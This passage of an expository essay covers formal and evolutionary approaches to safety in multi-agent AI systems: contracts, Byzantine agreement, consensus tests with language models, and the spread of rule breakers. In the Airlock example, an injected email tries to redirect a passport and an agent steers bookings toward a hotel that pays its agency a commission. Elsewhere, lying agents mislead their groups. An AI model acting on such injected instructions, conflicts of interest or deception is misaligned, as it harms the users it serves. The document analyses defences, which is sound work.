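Agents can also collide even when each obeys a certified contract. In the doorway example, one contract lets robot A go first, and another, equally good, lets robot B go first. If A follows the first and B follows the second, both set off and collide. Adalat and colleagues prevent this by having all the agents agree on the active contract and change it only between episodes. A group of agents from different companies would need some equivalent way to agree on a contract and to know that everyone had switched.

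Each agent must also be able to compute its own filter from what it can observe. If robot B can't detect whether robot A has passed through the doorway, it can't determine when its filter allows it to move.

### Assuming that a partner usually complies

In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Kalagarla, Low and colleagues study two agents that partly trust each other. Each agent has a rule to follow, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and each assumes that the other will follow its rule with at least a stated probability. Among the behaviours that meet this condition, each agent assumes its partner will choose the one that is worst for the team's reward.

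If two agents break their rules with probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂, the probability that at least one does is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Two agents that each comply with probability 0.9 therefore both comply with probability at least 0.8. This bound holds whether or not their failures are independent, so it covers agents that fail together because they share a model. The probability that both comply is 0.81 if their failures are independent, 0.9 if they always coincide, and 0.8 if they never coincide.

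The bound weakens quickly as the group grows. With ten agents that each comply with probability 0.9, the failure probabilities add up to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 that 100 agents all comply, each must comply with probability at least 0.999.

Kalagarla and colleagues tested the method on grids where the agents' moves don't always go as intended. On the largest grid, 8 by 8 squares, planning for each agent separately took under a minute, while planning for both together took nine and a half hours. The separate plans achieved 98.6% of the best possible reward.

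A partner that breaks its rule too often does limited damage in this model, because neither agent's moves affect where the other can go. Suppose the partner complies with probability 0.7 instead of the promised 0.9. The first agent still complies with probability 0.9, and the lower bound on the probability that both comply falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The method's guarantee of a minimum team reward no longer holds.

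The calculation is harder when agents can interfere with each other, as they do in a line of cars. It still works if the agents have a fixed order. If the first complies with probability at least 0.9, and the second complies with probability at least 0.9 whenever the first does, both comply at least 81% of the time. But the calculation can fail badly if the assumptions are circular. For example, two agents might both comply on 1% of days and both break the rules on the other 99%. Each always complies when the other does, so each meets the guarantee "at least 90% reliable if its partner complies", yet the pair is almost never safe.

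*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* lets agents interact, but assumes that each one can stay idle without obstructing the others. In one of its tests, chess pieces cooperate to open the gates of a maze. The pieces can share a square, so an idle piece never blocks another. In a real warehouse, a robot could violate the assumption by parking in an aisle.

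### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Two results from 2026 seem to cast doubt on the whole approach, because they prove that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe group.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents each agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for how capabilities combine to produce new ones. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability. The counterexample needs only three capabilities, which might be reading medical records, posting to a public website, and publishing medical records. The third is forbidden, and the only rule is that the first two together produce it. An agent that can only read records is safe, and so is an agent that can only post, but together they can publish the records.

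The failure depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If each new capability required only one existing one, one of the agents could produce alone anything that the pair could produce. Spera found rules with several inputs in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of AI tool use. Such combinations are therefore common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't show how often they are dangerous. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new, since security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions.

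Spera concludes that checking components separately and then combining them gives no formal guarantee that the system is safe. That is correct, but certified contracts also include a check of the combination. Spera proposes a similar check, which pools all the agents' capabilities, applies the rules, and looks for anything forbidden in the result. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list.

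The model also assumes that agents will use any capability they have, so it cannot represent a promise not to use one. In the example, the second agent could promise never to post material it received from the first, and a filter could enforce that promise. This would prevent the dangerous combination without removing either agent's capabilities.

Franco and Gershenson use the numbered senders and receivers described earlier, where a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match. They call an agent safe in isolation if it does nothing dangerous when it runs alone. This is a weak standard, since a receiver meets it only because there is no sender to message it.

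A contract records what an agent guarantees and what it assumes about its partner. Sender 1 guarantees that it sends only the number 1. Receiver 2 guarantees that it does nothing dangerous as long as nobody sends it the number 2. The sender's guarantee satisfies the receiver's assumption, so the pair passes. Sender 1 and receiver 1 fail the same check. Contracts therefore classify every such pair correctly, which Franco and Gershenson prove no list of approved agents can do. A list gives each agent a single verdict regardless of its partner.

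Franco and Gershenson also prove that a whole group can in principle be checked if the agents' memory, messages and tools all have finite limits and a computer can recognise a dangerous request. A computer can simulate the group until it stops or returns to an earlier state. If each agent has at most N possible states, a group of n agents has at most Nⁿ. With 10,000 states per agent, two agents have up to 100 million combined states and three have up to a trillion. Agents built on language models have far more than 10,000 states each.

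Shields avoid some of this difficulty because the computer checks the permitted actions in a simplified model, not how each agent chooses among them. A language model with billions of parameters is no harder to shield than a simple program if both can take the same few actions. But the simplified model must include every action that matters. If it leaves out a channel from the sender to the receiver, the computer may certify a dangerous pair as safe.

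A certified contract also applies only to the group that the computer checked. If a new robot joins the warehouse, the list of states changes and the computer has to repeat the check. On an open network, a new agent that has no filter and has never agreed to a contract can start sending messages before anyone repeats the check.

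## Proofs that tolerate a limited number of rule breakers

A single rule breaker can invalidate most of the guarantees described so far. Another type of proof still holds if a limited number of agents break the rules in any way. Computer scientists developed such proofs for groups of computers that must reach the same decision even if some of them are faulty or malicious. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem as a story about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Researchers now call the problem Byzantine agreement, and they call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different agents.

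Circular contracts need this kind of agreement, because robots that follow different contracts can collide, as in the doorway example. Suppose a coordinator announces which contract robots A and B should use, "A first" or "B first". A faulty coordinator could tell each robot to go first. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All honest robots follow the same contract.
- If the coordinator is honest, they follow the contract it announced.

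### Three agents can't tolerate one liar

An obvious safeguard is for the robots to tell each other what they heard from the coordinator. Lamport and colleagues show that this isn't enough when messages are unsigned. Compare two situations:

1. The coordinator is honest and tells both robots "A first". Robot B lies to A, claiming that it heard "B first".
2. The coordinator lies, telling A "A first" and B "B first". Robot B honestly tells A that it heard "B first".

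Robot A receives identical messages in both situations. It must obey the coordinator if the coordinator is honest, and it can't tell whether it is, so it always obeys. Robot B must also obey, because A might be the liar. When the coordinator lies, both robots set off and collide. Further rounds of messages don't help as long as the liar keeps its story consistent.

### Four agents can

We now add a third robot, D. After the announcement, each robot tells the other two what it heard. Each then follows the majority of three reports, its own and the two it received.

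If robot D is the liar, A and B each have two true reports and at most one false one, so they follow the honest coordinator. If the coordinator is the liar, all three robots are honest and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three reports and the same majority. For example, if the coordinator tells A and D "A first" but tells B "B first", every robot counts two votes to one for "A first".

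In general, a group of n agents can tolerate f liars only if n ≥ 3f + 1. For example, six agents can't tolerate two liars. If some protocol let them, three agents could run it by each simulating two of the six. One liar among the three would control only two simulated agents, so the three could reach agreement despite the liar, which is impossible.

Lamport and colleagues also give an algorithm that works whenever n is at least 3f + 1. To handle more liars, the agents pass on reports about reports. The algorithm needs 9 messages for four agents and one liar, 156 for seven agents and two liars, and 3,609 for ten agents and three liars. It assumes that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them, and that an agent can tell when an expected message is missing.

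The tolerated share is therefore just under one third, or 33 agents in a group of 100. The guarantee covers only agreement. A liar can't make honest robots adopt conflicting plans, but a faulty robot can still drive into the doorway out of turn. The robots may also agree on a useless plan if a faulty coordinator proposes one. Lamport and colleagues suggest collecting every agent's opinion and taking a majority vote. A few liars can then change the result only if the honest agents are almost evenly split.

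### What signatures change

A liar can deceive a group of three because nobody can check what the coordinator told someone else. Digital signatures solve this, because only the sender can produce its signature and anyone can verify it. If the coordinator sends conflicting orders, the robots exchange them, see its signature on both, and know that it lied. Both then apply the same fallback rule, such as "A goes first if the orders conflict". Robot B can't frame an honest coordinator, because it can't forge the coordinator's signature.

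With signatures, honest agents can agree regardless of how many liars there are, but only if they can tell when a message is missing. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, an agent can't tell whether a reply is missing because of a liar or a slow connection, and the one-third limit returns. An agent can wait for only n − f replies, because f agents may never answer. Two agents that each act on n − f replies share at least n − 2f sources. At least one shared source must be honest, or liars could lead the two agents to contradictory decisions. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which again gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

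### When every agent could gain by cheating

These proofs assume that most agents run the protocol faithfully. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, objected that no limit on the number of deviating agents is credible when all of them could gain by deviating. They designed a service whose members store backups of one another's files. Each member wants its own files stored, but would prefer to spend as little disk space, bandwidth and computing time as possible on the others. Their model has three types of agent:

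- **Byzantine** agents may do anything.
- **Altruistic** agents follow the protocol even when cheating would pay.
- **Rational** agents deviate if and only if they gain by it.

The core protocol works without any altruistic agents. It needs n ≥ 3f + 2, so a group of 30 can include 9 Byzantine agents even if the other 21 are all selfish. Aiyer and colleagues looked for ways in which a selfish agent could profit from cheating, and removed them:

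- If an agent withholds a message that another expects, the other stops communicating with it until the message arrives.
- An agent might falsely report a timeout to avoid forwarding a long command. The timeout message is therefore as long as the longest possible command, so the lie saves no bandwidth.
- Agents that call a timeout too early or too late have to send extra messages as a penance.
- Agents take turns to propose what the group does next, so each has a reason to keep the system running.

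The extra agent in 3f + 2 removes a conflict of interest. An agent whose proposal is late might obstruct the group to get the proposal adopted, so there must be enough other agents to finish without the late one.

The proof first shows that the group reaches agreement if every rational agent follows the protocol. It then shows that no agent gains by withholding, altering, mistiming or adding a message. The protocol is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

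The proof doesn't cover rational agents that change their behaviour together. Aiyer and colleagues count them as Byzantine, so a company that ran 10 of the 30 agents for its own benefit would exceed the limit of 9. They also assume that members get far more from the service than they put into it and won't risk losing it. If the service stops being worthwhile, rational agents stop doing their share of the work. The group may then stall, but it won't make conflicting decisions.

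### Tests with language models

The theorems apply to honest agents that execute an algorithm exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement by discussion. Each honest agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

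Even without malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for the Qwen3-14B model and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of 4 agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned them that some participants might be malicious, and in 75.4% without the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. With up to three, the group was within the limit of n ≥ 3f + 1, so a suitable algorithm could have reached agreement. But a single malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate, although the experiment made the problem easier by requiring malicious agents to send everyone the same message. Most failures were timeouts, which are less dangerous than conflicting decisions unless the group has to act quickly. Both models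 are small and date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

One remedy is to let ordinary software run the protocol. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found that language-model agents could fail to agree even when the number of rule breakers was well below the theoretical limit. Passing their messages through classical filters, which discard outlying proposals, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. The language model then only has to supply a proposal, and the software carries out the steps that the theorem covers.

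If a question has a correct answer, agents can also judge one another's work. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested groups of seven agents on 30 commonsense questions. Four agents used GPT-5, two used the weaker GPT-4o, and one lied and always claimed complete confidence. Under a method that relies on stated confidence, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before the discussion to 14.3% after it. When each agent instead scored the others' answers itself and ignored up to three that scored lower than its own, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

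This protection requires more computation. Seven agents need 49 calls to a language model for three rounds of discussion, compared with 7 if each just answers the question. Lee and colleagues prove that any answer an agent keeps has scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But a language model assigns the scores, so an agent can still keep a wrong answer that is persuasive. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) instead has separate evaluator agents score the answers. This prevents malicious leaders from delaying a decision, but a majority of the evaluators must be honest.

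Agents can also agree on something false, and a protocol that guarantees agreement does not prevent this. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how eight models revise their positions after hearing from others, and used the results to study populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the models, the population came to believe false claims confidently, however the agents were connected.

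### Checking every action before it runs

Another approach checks each action before it takes effect, so safety doesn't depend on how many agents are malicious. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate their Airlock with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 payment.

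Before each action, the agent must prove that the contract will still hold whatever the outcome, in every situation consistent with what it can observe. For example, an agent that has already committed €900 can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 is within the budget, because the total can't exceed €1,900. It can't prove this for a booking capped at €1,200, so the Airlock won't run that request.

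In the example, the agent also tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating, and the hotel then receives a rating of only 5. Later, an email instructs the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or recognise that the email is an attack.

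The guarantee follows by induction, since the contract holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it. While the agent prepares its next request, the Airlock monitors the contract and can end it before a change in circumstances causes a breach. The agent must also prove that the tool's description covers the action, since "every listed outcome is safe" is trivially true if the description lists no outcomes.

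The agent's intentions play no part in this argument, so the family doesn't have to trust the agency. It does have to trust the system around the agent:

- **The checker.** It must accept only valid proofs, and the Airlock must run exactly the action that the proof covers.
- **The tool descriptions.** They must include every possible effect. If a hotel can add a fee that the description leaves out, the agent can overspend while appearing to stay within budget.
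- **The contract.** It must express what the parties want. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can satisfy it with a useless trip.
- **Coverage of every channel.** If the agent can also use the family's email account directly, it can accept an offer there without any check.

Someone has to write the contract and the tool descriptions in a formal language, although templates could make this easier. The agent then needs a proof for every action. Proofs are easy to check but can be hard to find, and a safe action can't run if the agent fails to prove it is safe. The family might therefore get a refund at the deadline instead of a trip. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find proofs in time or what the whole process costs. They also warn that enforceable contracts could help agents coordinate in ways that harm others.

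### When the limit itself is uncertain

An Airlock constrains only the agents inside it. For other agents, Byzantine agreement still depends on a limit f that the designer chooses in advance. A group of 100 agents loses its guarantee if more than 33 break the rules. Each additional rule breaker the group tolerates requires two more honest agents, so tolerating 34 would take a group of 103.

Aiyer and colleagues justify their limit by assuming that a trusted authority controls who can join and gives each member a single identity. On an open network, one owner could create hundreds of agents. The limit is also less secure if agents fail together, which Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model do. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) says it is unsafe to assume that language models checking one another's work are independent.

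The number of rule breakers can also change while the system is running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that standard proofs treat this number as fixed and known, even though malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another. A group of 100 agents with 20 rule breakers is within the limit today, but the proof does not rule out 40 next month. Whether the number grows depends partly on how much agents gain by breaking the rules and how readily other agents copy the rule breakers.

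## Evolutionary models: when rule breakers can spread

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the central concept of evolutionary game theory, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in 1973. They wanted to explain why fights between animals of the same species rarely cause serious injury. They simulated five fighting styles and concluded that a "retaliator", which makes harmless displays and fights dangerously only if its opponent does, was stable (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). Critics soon questioned the simulation's numbers, but economists and other social scientists took up the concept.

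### When a rule resists rare rule breakers

An evolutionarily stable strategy earns more than any rare invader once nearly everyone uses it. Write π(s|t) for what strategy s earns against strategy t. A resident strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of these conditions holds:

- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ)
- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ)

While invaders are rare, almost everyone's partner is a resident, so an invader dies out if it scores lower against residents than they score against each other. If it scores the same, the rare meetings between invaders decide whether it spreads, and the residents' strategy is stable only if residents score higher against invaders than invaders do against each other. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, breaking the rule is evolutionarily stable and keeping it isn't, because breaking it always gives a higher payoff.

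This definition doesn't specify how rare the invaders must be. Suppose they make up a share ε of the population and agents meet at random. A resident then earns (1 − ε)π(σ|σ) + επ(σ|μ) on average, and an invader earns (1 − ε)π(μ|σ) + επ(μ|μ). The invasion barrier is the value of ε above which the invader earns more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a theorem that a strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when a single barrier above zero holds against every invader. The barrier may be tiny, so an evolutionarily stable rule can still collapse when 5% of agents break it.

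Replicator dynamics turn these comparisons into a forecast. If strategy i has share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ, and the population's average payoff is f̄, the share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In a version that moves in generations, each strategy's next share is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. For example, if rule breakers make up 10% of a population that plays the single-round prisoner's dilemma, they earn 4.6 while the population average is 2.89, so their share rises to 16%. Over the next three generations it reaches 25%, 37% and 52%.

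### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Agents have more reason to keep a rule if they will meet again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents play another round with probability δ after each round, so they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The always-defect strategy breaks the rule in every round.

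With δ = 0.9, a pair plays 10 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 3 points in each round. A defector that meets a tit-for-tat agent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while its partner earns 0 and then 1 in each of the nine. The average totals are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

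A rare defector earns 14 while the tit-for-tat agents around it earn 30. Defectors do better only if they are so common that tit-for-tat agents seldom meet each other. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), give the formula for the break-even point. If strategy A earns a against itself and b against B, and B earns c against A and d against itself, the two earn the same when A's share is

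x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

For tit-for-tat, this is (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17, or about 6%. Defectors therefore spread only if less than about 6% of the population uses tit-for-tat, and above that share tit-for-tat spreads instead.

The barrier depends on how likely agents are to meet again. Against tit-for-tat, a defector scores 2 points more than a cooperator in the first round and 2 fewer in every later round. It does worse overall if pairs play more than two rounds on average, which means a continuation probability above 0.5.

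| Probability of another round | Average number of rounds | Share above which defectors spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.52 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.5% |

These figures apply only to invaders that always defect. An agent that alternates between breaking and keeping the rule earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against tit-for-tat. This total is higher than the total from steady cooperation if δ is below two thirds. At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat can therefore resist invaders that always defect but not invaders that alternate.

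### Mistakes and retaliation

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which agents never acted by mistake. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) describe how mistakes lower the payoff when two tit-for-tat agents play each other. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. In a very long game, even rare mistakes make all four combinations of moves equally common, so each agent's average payoff falls from 3 points a round to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

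The effect on safety is worse, because each agent in this population breaks the rule in half of all rounds, even though every agent still uses tit-for-tat and no invader has spread. Even without mistakes, a tit-for-tat agent breaks the rule in nine of the ten rounds it plays against a defector. If the rule is to keep a safe braking distance, a car that tailgates in retaliation counts as a rule breaker under the proof. The number of tit-for-tat agents can therefore be much higher than the number of agents that satisfy the proof's assumption.

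*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024) analyses one remedy, a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives some defections. Forgiveness ends the cycle of retaliation but also rewards defectors. With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above, if the residents forgive more than 44% of defections, a rare defector earns more than they do.

Another remedy is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. After one mistake, two agents using it both defect once and then cooperate again. But an agent that always defects can exploit a win-stay, lose-shift agent every second round. With δ = 0.9, the defector earns about 31 points, while the residents earn 30 with each other, so win-stay, lose-shift fails in this game. Imhof and colleagues study a game in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. In large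 populations with rare mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift prevails over always-defect only if b is more than three times c. If some agents also play tit-for-tat, b only has to be more than twice c.

The order of moves also affects whether cooperation is stable. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) studies strategies that remember one round. It finds that none of the cooperative strategies it examines is evolutionarily stable when agents take turns and mistakes occur. Software agents often take turns when they exchange messages.

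### How retaliation disappears

Tit-for-tat can also become less common without any mistakes. While everyone cooperates, tit-for-tat agents and agents that always cooperate behave identically and earn the same 30 points, so their shares of the population drift at random. A defector earns 50 points from an agent that always cooperates but 14 from a tit-for-tat agent. Once more than 44% of the population always cooperates, a rare defector earns more than 30 points on average and can spread.

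*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) shows that this weakness is general. No pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable when future interaction is likely enough.

For example, suppose a few agents in a tit-for-tat population defect in the first round and then copy their partners. When a tit-for-tat agent meets one of them, the two take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat agent earns about 24 points. A more tolerant agent, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, overlooks the first defection and earns 27. It earns as much as tit-for-tat against everyone else, so it spreads. But the tolerant agent is easy to exploit, because an agent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and earns about 41 points.

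*No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) extends the result by showing that, whatever equilibrium a population reaches, some harmless-looking strategy can drift in and allow another to invade that couldn't have done so alone. More sophisticated strategies don't prevent this. In simulations with no limit on how complex strategies could be, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

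*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if agents always have some chance of making a mistake. The strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Without mistakes, agents that differ only in how they would react to a defection earn the same, because no defection ever occurs. Mistakes make every situation arise occasionally, so these differences affect what agents earn.

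### Chance in small populations

Replicator dynamics assume a population so large that luck averages out. In a small population, a strategy can take over by chance without scoring higher than its rivals. In the model that Nowak and colleagues use, agents reproduce one at a time, with probability proportional to their success, and each new agent replaces another chosen at random. If a newcomer's strategy scores the same as everyone else's, it has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N agents. Unconditional cooperators score the same as tit-for-tat agents when only those two strategies are present, so each new one in a tit-for-tat population of 100 has a 1% chance of its strategy taking over.

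Luck can also help a rule become established. Nowak and colleagues prove that a single tit-for-tat agent in a large population of defectors has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if x* is below one third and payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction. With the payoffs used here, a better than 1/N chance requires pairs to play more than 3 rounds on average, or more than 10.5 in a population of three.

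In another of their examples, which of two strategies is stable depends on the size of the population. Only the first is stable with up to 12 agents, both are stable with 13 to 52, and only the second is stable with 53 or more. It isn't obvious what population size to use for AI agents. If a million assistants run on models from four companies, and each company sets the behaviour of all its assistants, the relevant population may have four members.

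Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations could cycle from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to always-defect. Averaged over time, tit-for-tat could make up almost the whole population. In their 2007 model, which had the same three strategies but included mistakes and indefinitely long games, always-defect won instead. Even a high average share of tit-for-tat would be little help to a safety proof, because the proof would fail during each period of defection.

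### A stable rule with a steady supply of rule breakers

If a rule has none of these weaknesses, rule breakers always earn less than rule followers. Rule breakers can still persist because new ones keep appearing. For example, a developer might release a faulty update, or a user might switch off a filter.

If a proportion u of rule followers turns into rule breakers each generation, and rule breakers earn a proportion s less than rule followers, then under replicator dynamics with discrete generations, the rule breakers' share of the population settles at u/s. For example, if 0.1% of rule followers turn into rule breakers each generation and rule breakers earn 10% less, rule breakers persist at 1% of the population. In a population of 100,000, that is 1,000 rule breakers, with about 100 disappearing each generation and about 100 new ones replacing them.

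The rule is secure in the evolutionary sense because 99% of agents follow it indefinitely. But in random groups of 50, the chance that all 49 of a compliant agent's partners also comply is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. About 39% of compliant agents therefore meet at least one rule breaker, and a safety proof that requires every agent to comply doesn't cover them.

| New rule breakers per generation | How much less they earn | Lasting share | Compliant agents that meet at least one |
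|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.002% | 10% | 0.02% | 1% |

Making rule breaking less profitable has a limited effect. Even if rule breakers earned nothing and disappeared within a generation, their replacements would still reach 5% of compliant agents. Reducing that share to 1% requires fewer new rule breakers.

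A proof that allows for more rule breakers also solves the problem in this example. Byzantine agreement among 50 agents tolerates up to 16 rule breakers, and if 1% of the population breaks the rules, a random group of 50 will almost never contain 17.

### The tolerated share and the invasion barrier

The invasion barrier depends on payoffs and the tolerated share depends on the proof, so either can be larger. In the table, the tolerated share is just under one third, as in Byzantine agreement, and the two invasion barriers are for tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.52. The table counts only agents that always defect as rule breakers, which assumes that tit-for-tat agents retaliate without breaking the safety rule.

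| Share of rule breakers | Does the proof apply? | Trend with a 94% barrier | Trend with a 14% barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | yes | shrinking | shrinking |
| 20% | yes | shrinking | growing |
| 50% | no | shrinking | growing |
| 97% | no | growing | growing |

When the barrier is higher than the share of defectors that the safety proof tolerates, a rule can recover from a shock that makes the proof invalid. Suppose the barrier is 94%, the proof tolerates one third, and a faulty update turns 80% of agents into defectors. Tit-for-tat agents still earn more than defectors, so the defectors decline, but their share stays above one third for six generations. The safety guarantee doesn't hold again until the seventh.

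When the barrier is below one third, a guarantee can hold now and fail later. If 20% of agents are defectors and the barrier is 14%, the proof applies because the defectors' share is below one third. But defectors earn 5.28 points on average and tit-for-tat agents earn 5.22, so the defectors' share slowly rises and passes one third after about 30 generations. An operator who checked only that the share was below one third would see no problem until then. The guarantee lasts only if the share stays below both one third and the barrier.

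The tolerated share also applies to each group that runs the protocol, not to the whole population. A group of four tolerates one rule breaker. If 20% of the population breaks the rules and groups form at random, about 18% of groups of four contain at least two rule breakers. In groups of 100, which tolerate 33, fewer than one in a thousand exceed the limit.

### How well AI agents fit the models

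Most evolutionary models assume that whoever copies a successful agent has compared long-run average payoffs. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* also considers agents that remember only some of their payoffs. For example, over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a defector earns more than a cooperator would in the first round but less in the other nine, so a user who saw only the first round would wrongly copy the defector.

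The models also assume that each agent has a fixed strategy. If so, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only how fast strategies spread. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five commercial language models in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Rescaling the payoffs substantially altered how often the language models cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. A barrier calculated from a language model's behaviour in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

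Results can also depend on which new strategies, or mutations, appear. Many models treat every mutation as equally likely. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with reasonable alternatives in two well-known models and found less cooperation in both. New rule-breaking strategies for AI agents aren't random if people design them for profit, and many agents may adopt one at once.

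The average rate of new rule breakers is misleading when deviations are correlated. An update that converts 20% of agents once every 200 generations has the same average rate as a steady conversion of 0.1% per generation. If rule breakers earn 10% less than rule followers, the steady conversion keeps them at 1% of the population. The update raises them to 20%, and they take about 30 generations to fall back to 1%. If the invasion barrier were below 20%, they would spread after the update instead.

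Researchers also have to decide which strategies to include in a model. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) show that a model with only tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect overestimates cooperation compared with one that includes every strategy based on the partner's last move. They note that cooperation is relatively easy to stabilise for someone who knows all the strategies that could invade. But they think the workings of commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent, so a designer may have to guess what other companies' agents could do.

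The calculations above assume that agents meet at random. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reviews how population structure affects which strategies win. Population structure also affects how many agents a proof protects. Rule breakers who make up 1% of a population never meet compliant agents if they deal only with each other, but they could reach far more than the 39% calculated for random meetings if they seek out compliant partners.

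Agents that can choose their partners may also escape retaliation. Leimar and McNamara note that switching partners can make cheating more effective, because a cheater can exploit one partner after another. With the payoffs used here, a defector that finds a new tit-for-tat partner after every round earns 50 points in ten rounds, while agents that stay together and cooperate earn 30. Removing this advantage would require either deducting more than 2 points from the defector for each switch or letting new partners know how it treated the previous ones.

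## Evolutionary models: punishment and reputation

Tit-for-tat deters a rule breaker only if it will meet its victim again. When agents change partners often, something else has to make rule breaking unprofitable. Other agents can penalize the rule breaker immediately, or they can tell others what they saw so that later partners refuse to cooperate with it.

### When a penalty is large enough

Suppose an agent gains g points by breaking the rule, others detect the violation with probability q, and the penalty is p points. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

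qp > g

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains at most 2 points by breaking the rule, so an expected penalty of more than 2 points removes the incentive. If others detect only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 points.

Punishing usually costs something too. Suppose a punisher pays 1 point to deduct 4 from any partner that breaks the rule, and detects every violation. An agent then earns:

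| | Against a punisher | Against a complier that never punishes | Against a rule breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Complier that never punishes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule breaker | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If every compliant agent punishes, a rule breaker earns 1 point whoever it meets. Punishers earn more on average than rule breakers as long as rule breakers make up less than half of the population. Punishment therefore raises the invasion barrier from zero to 50%, which is above the one-third limit of Byzantine agreement.

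### How enforcement decays

The weak point is the complier that never punishes, shown in the middle row of the table. It does at least as well as a punisher against every partner, and better against rule breakers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that other cooperators can exploit. This is the second-order problem, in which agents face the same dilemma about enforcing the rule as they did about following it.

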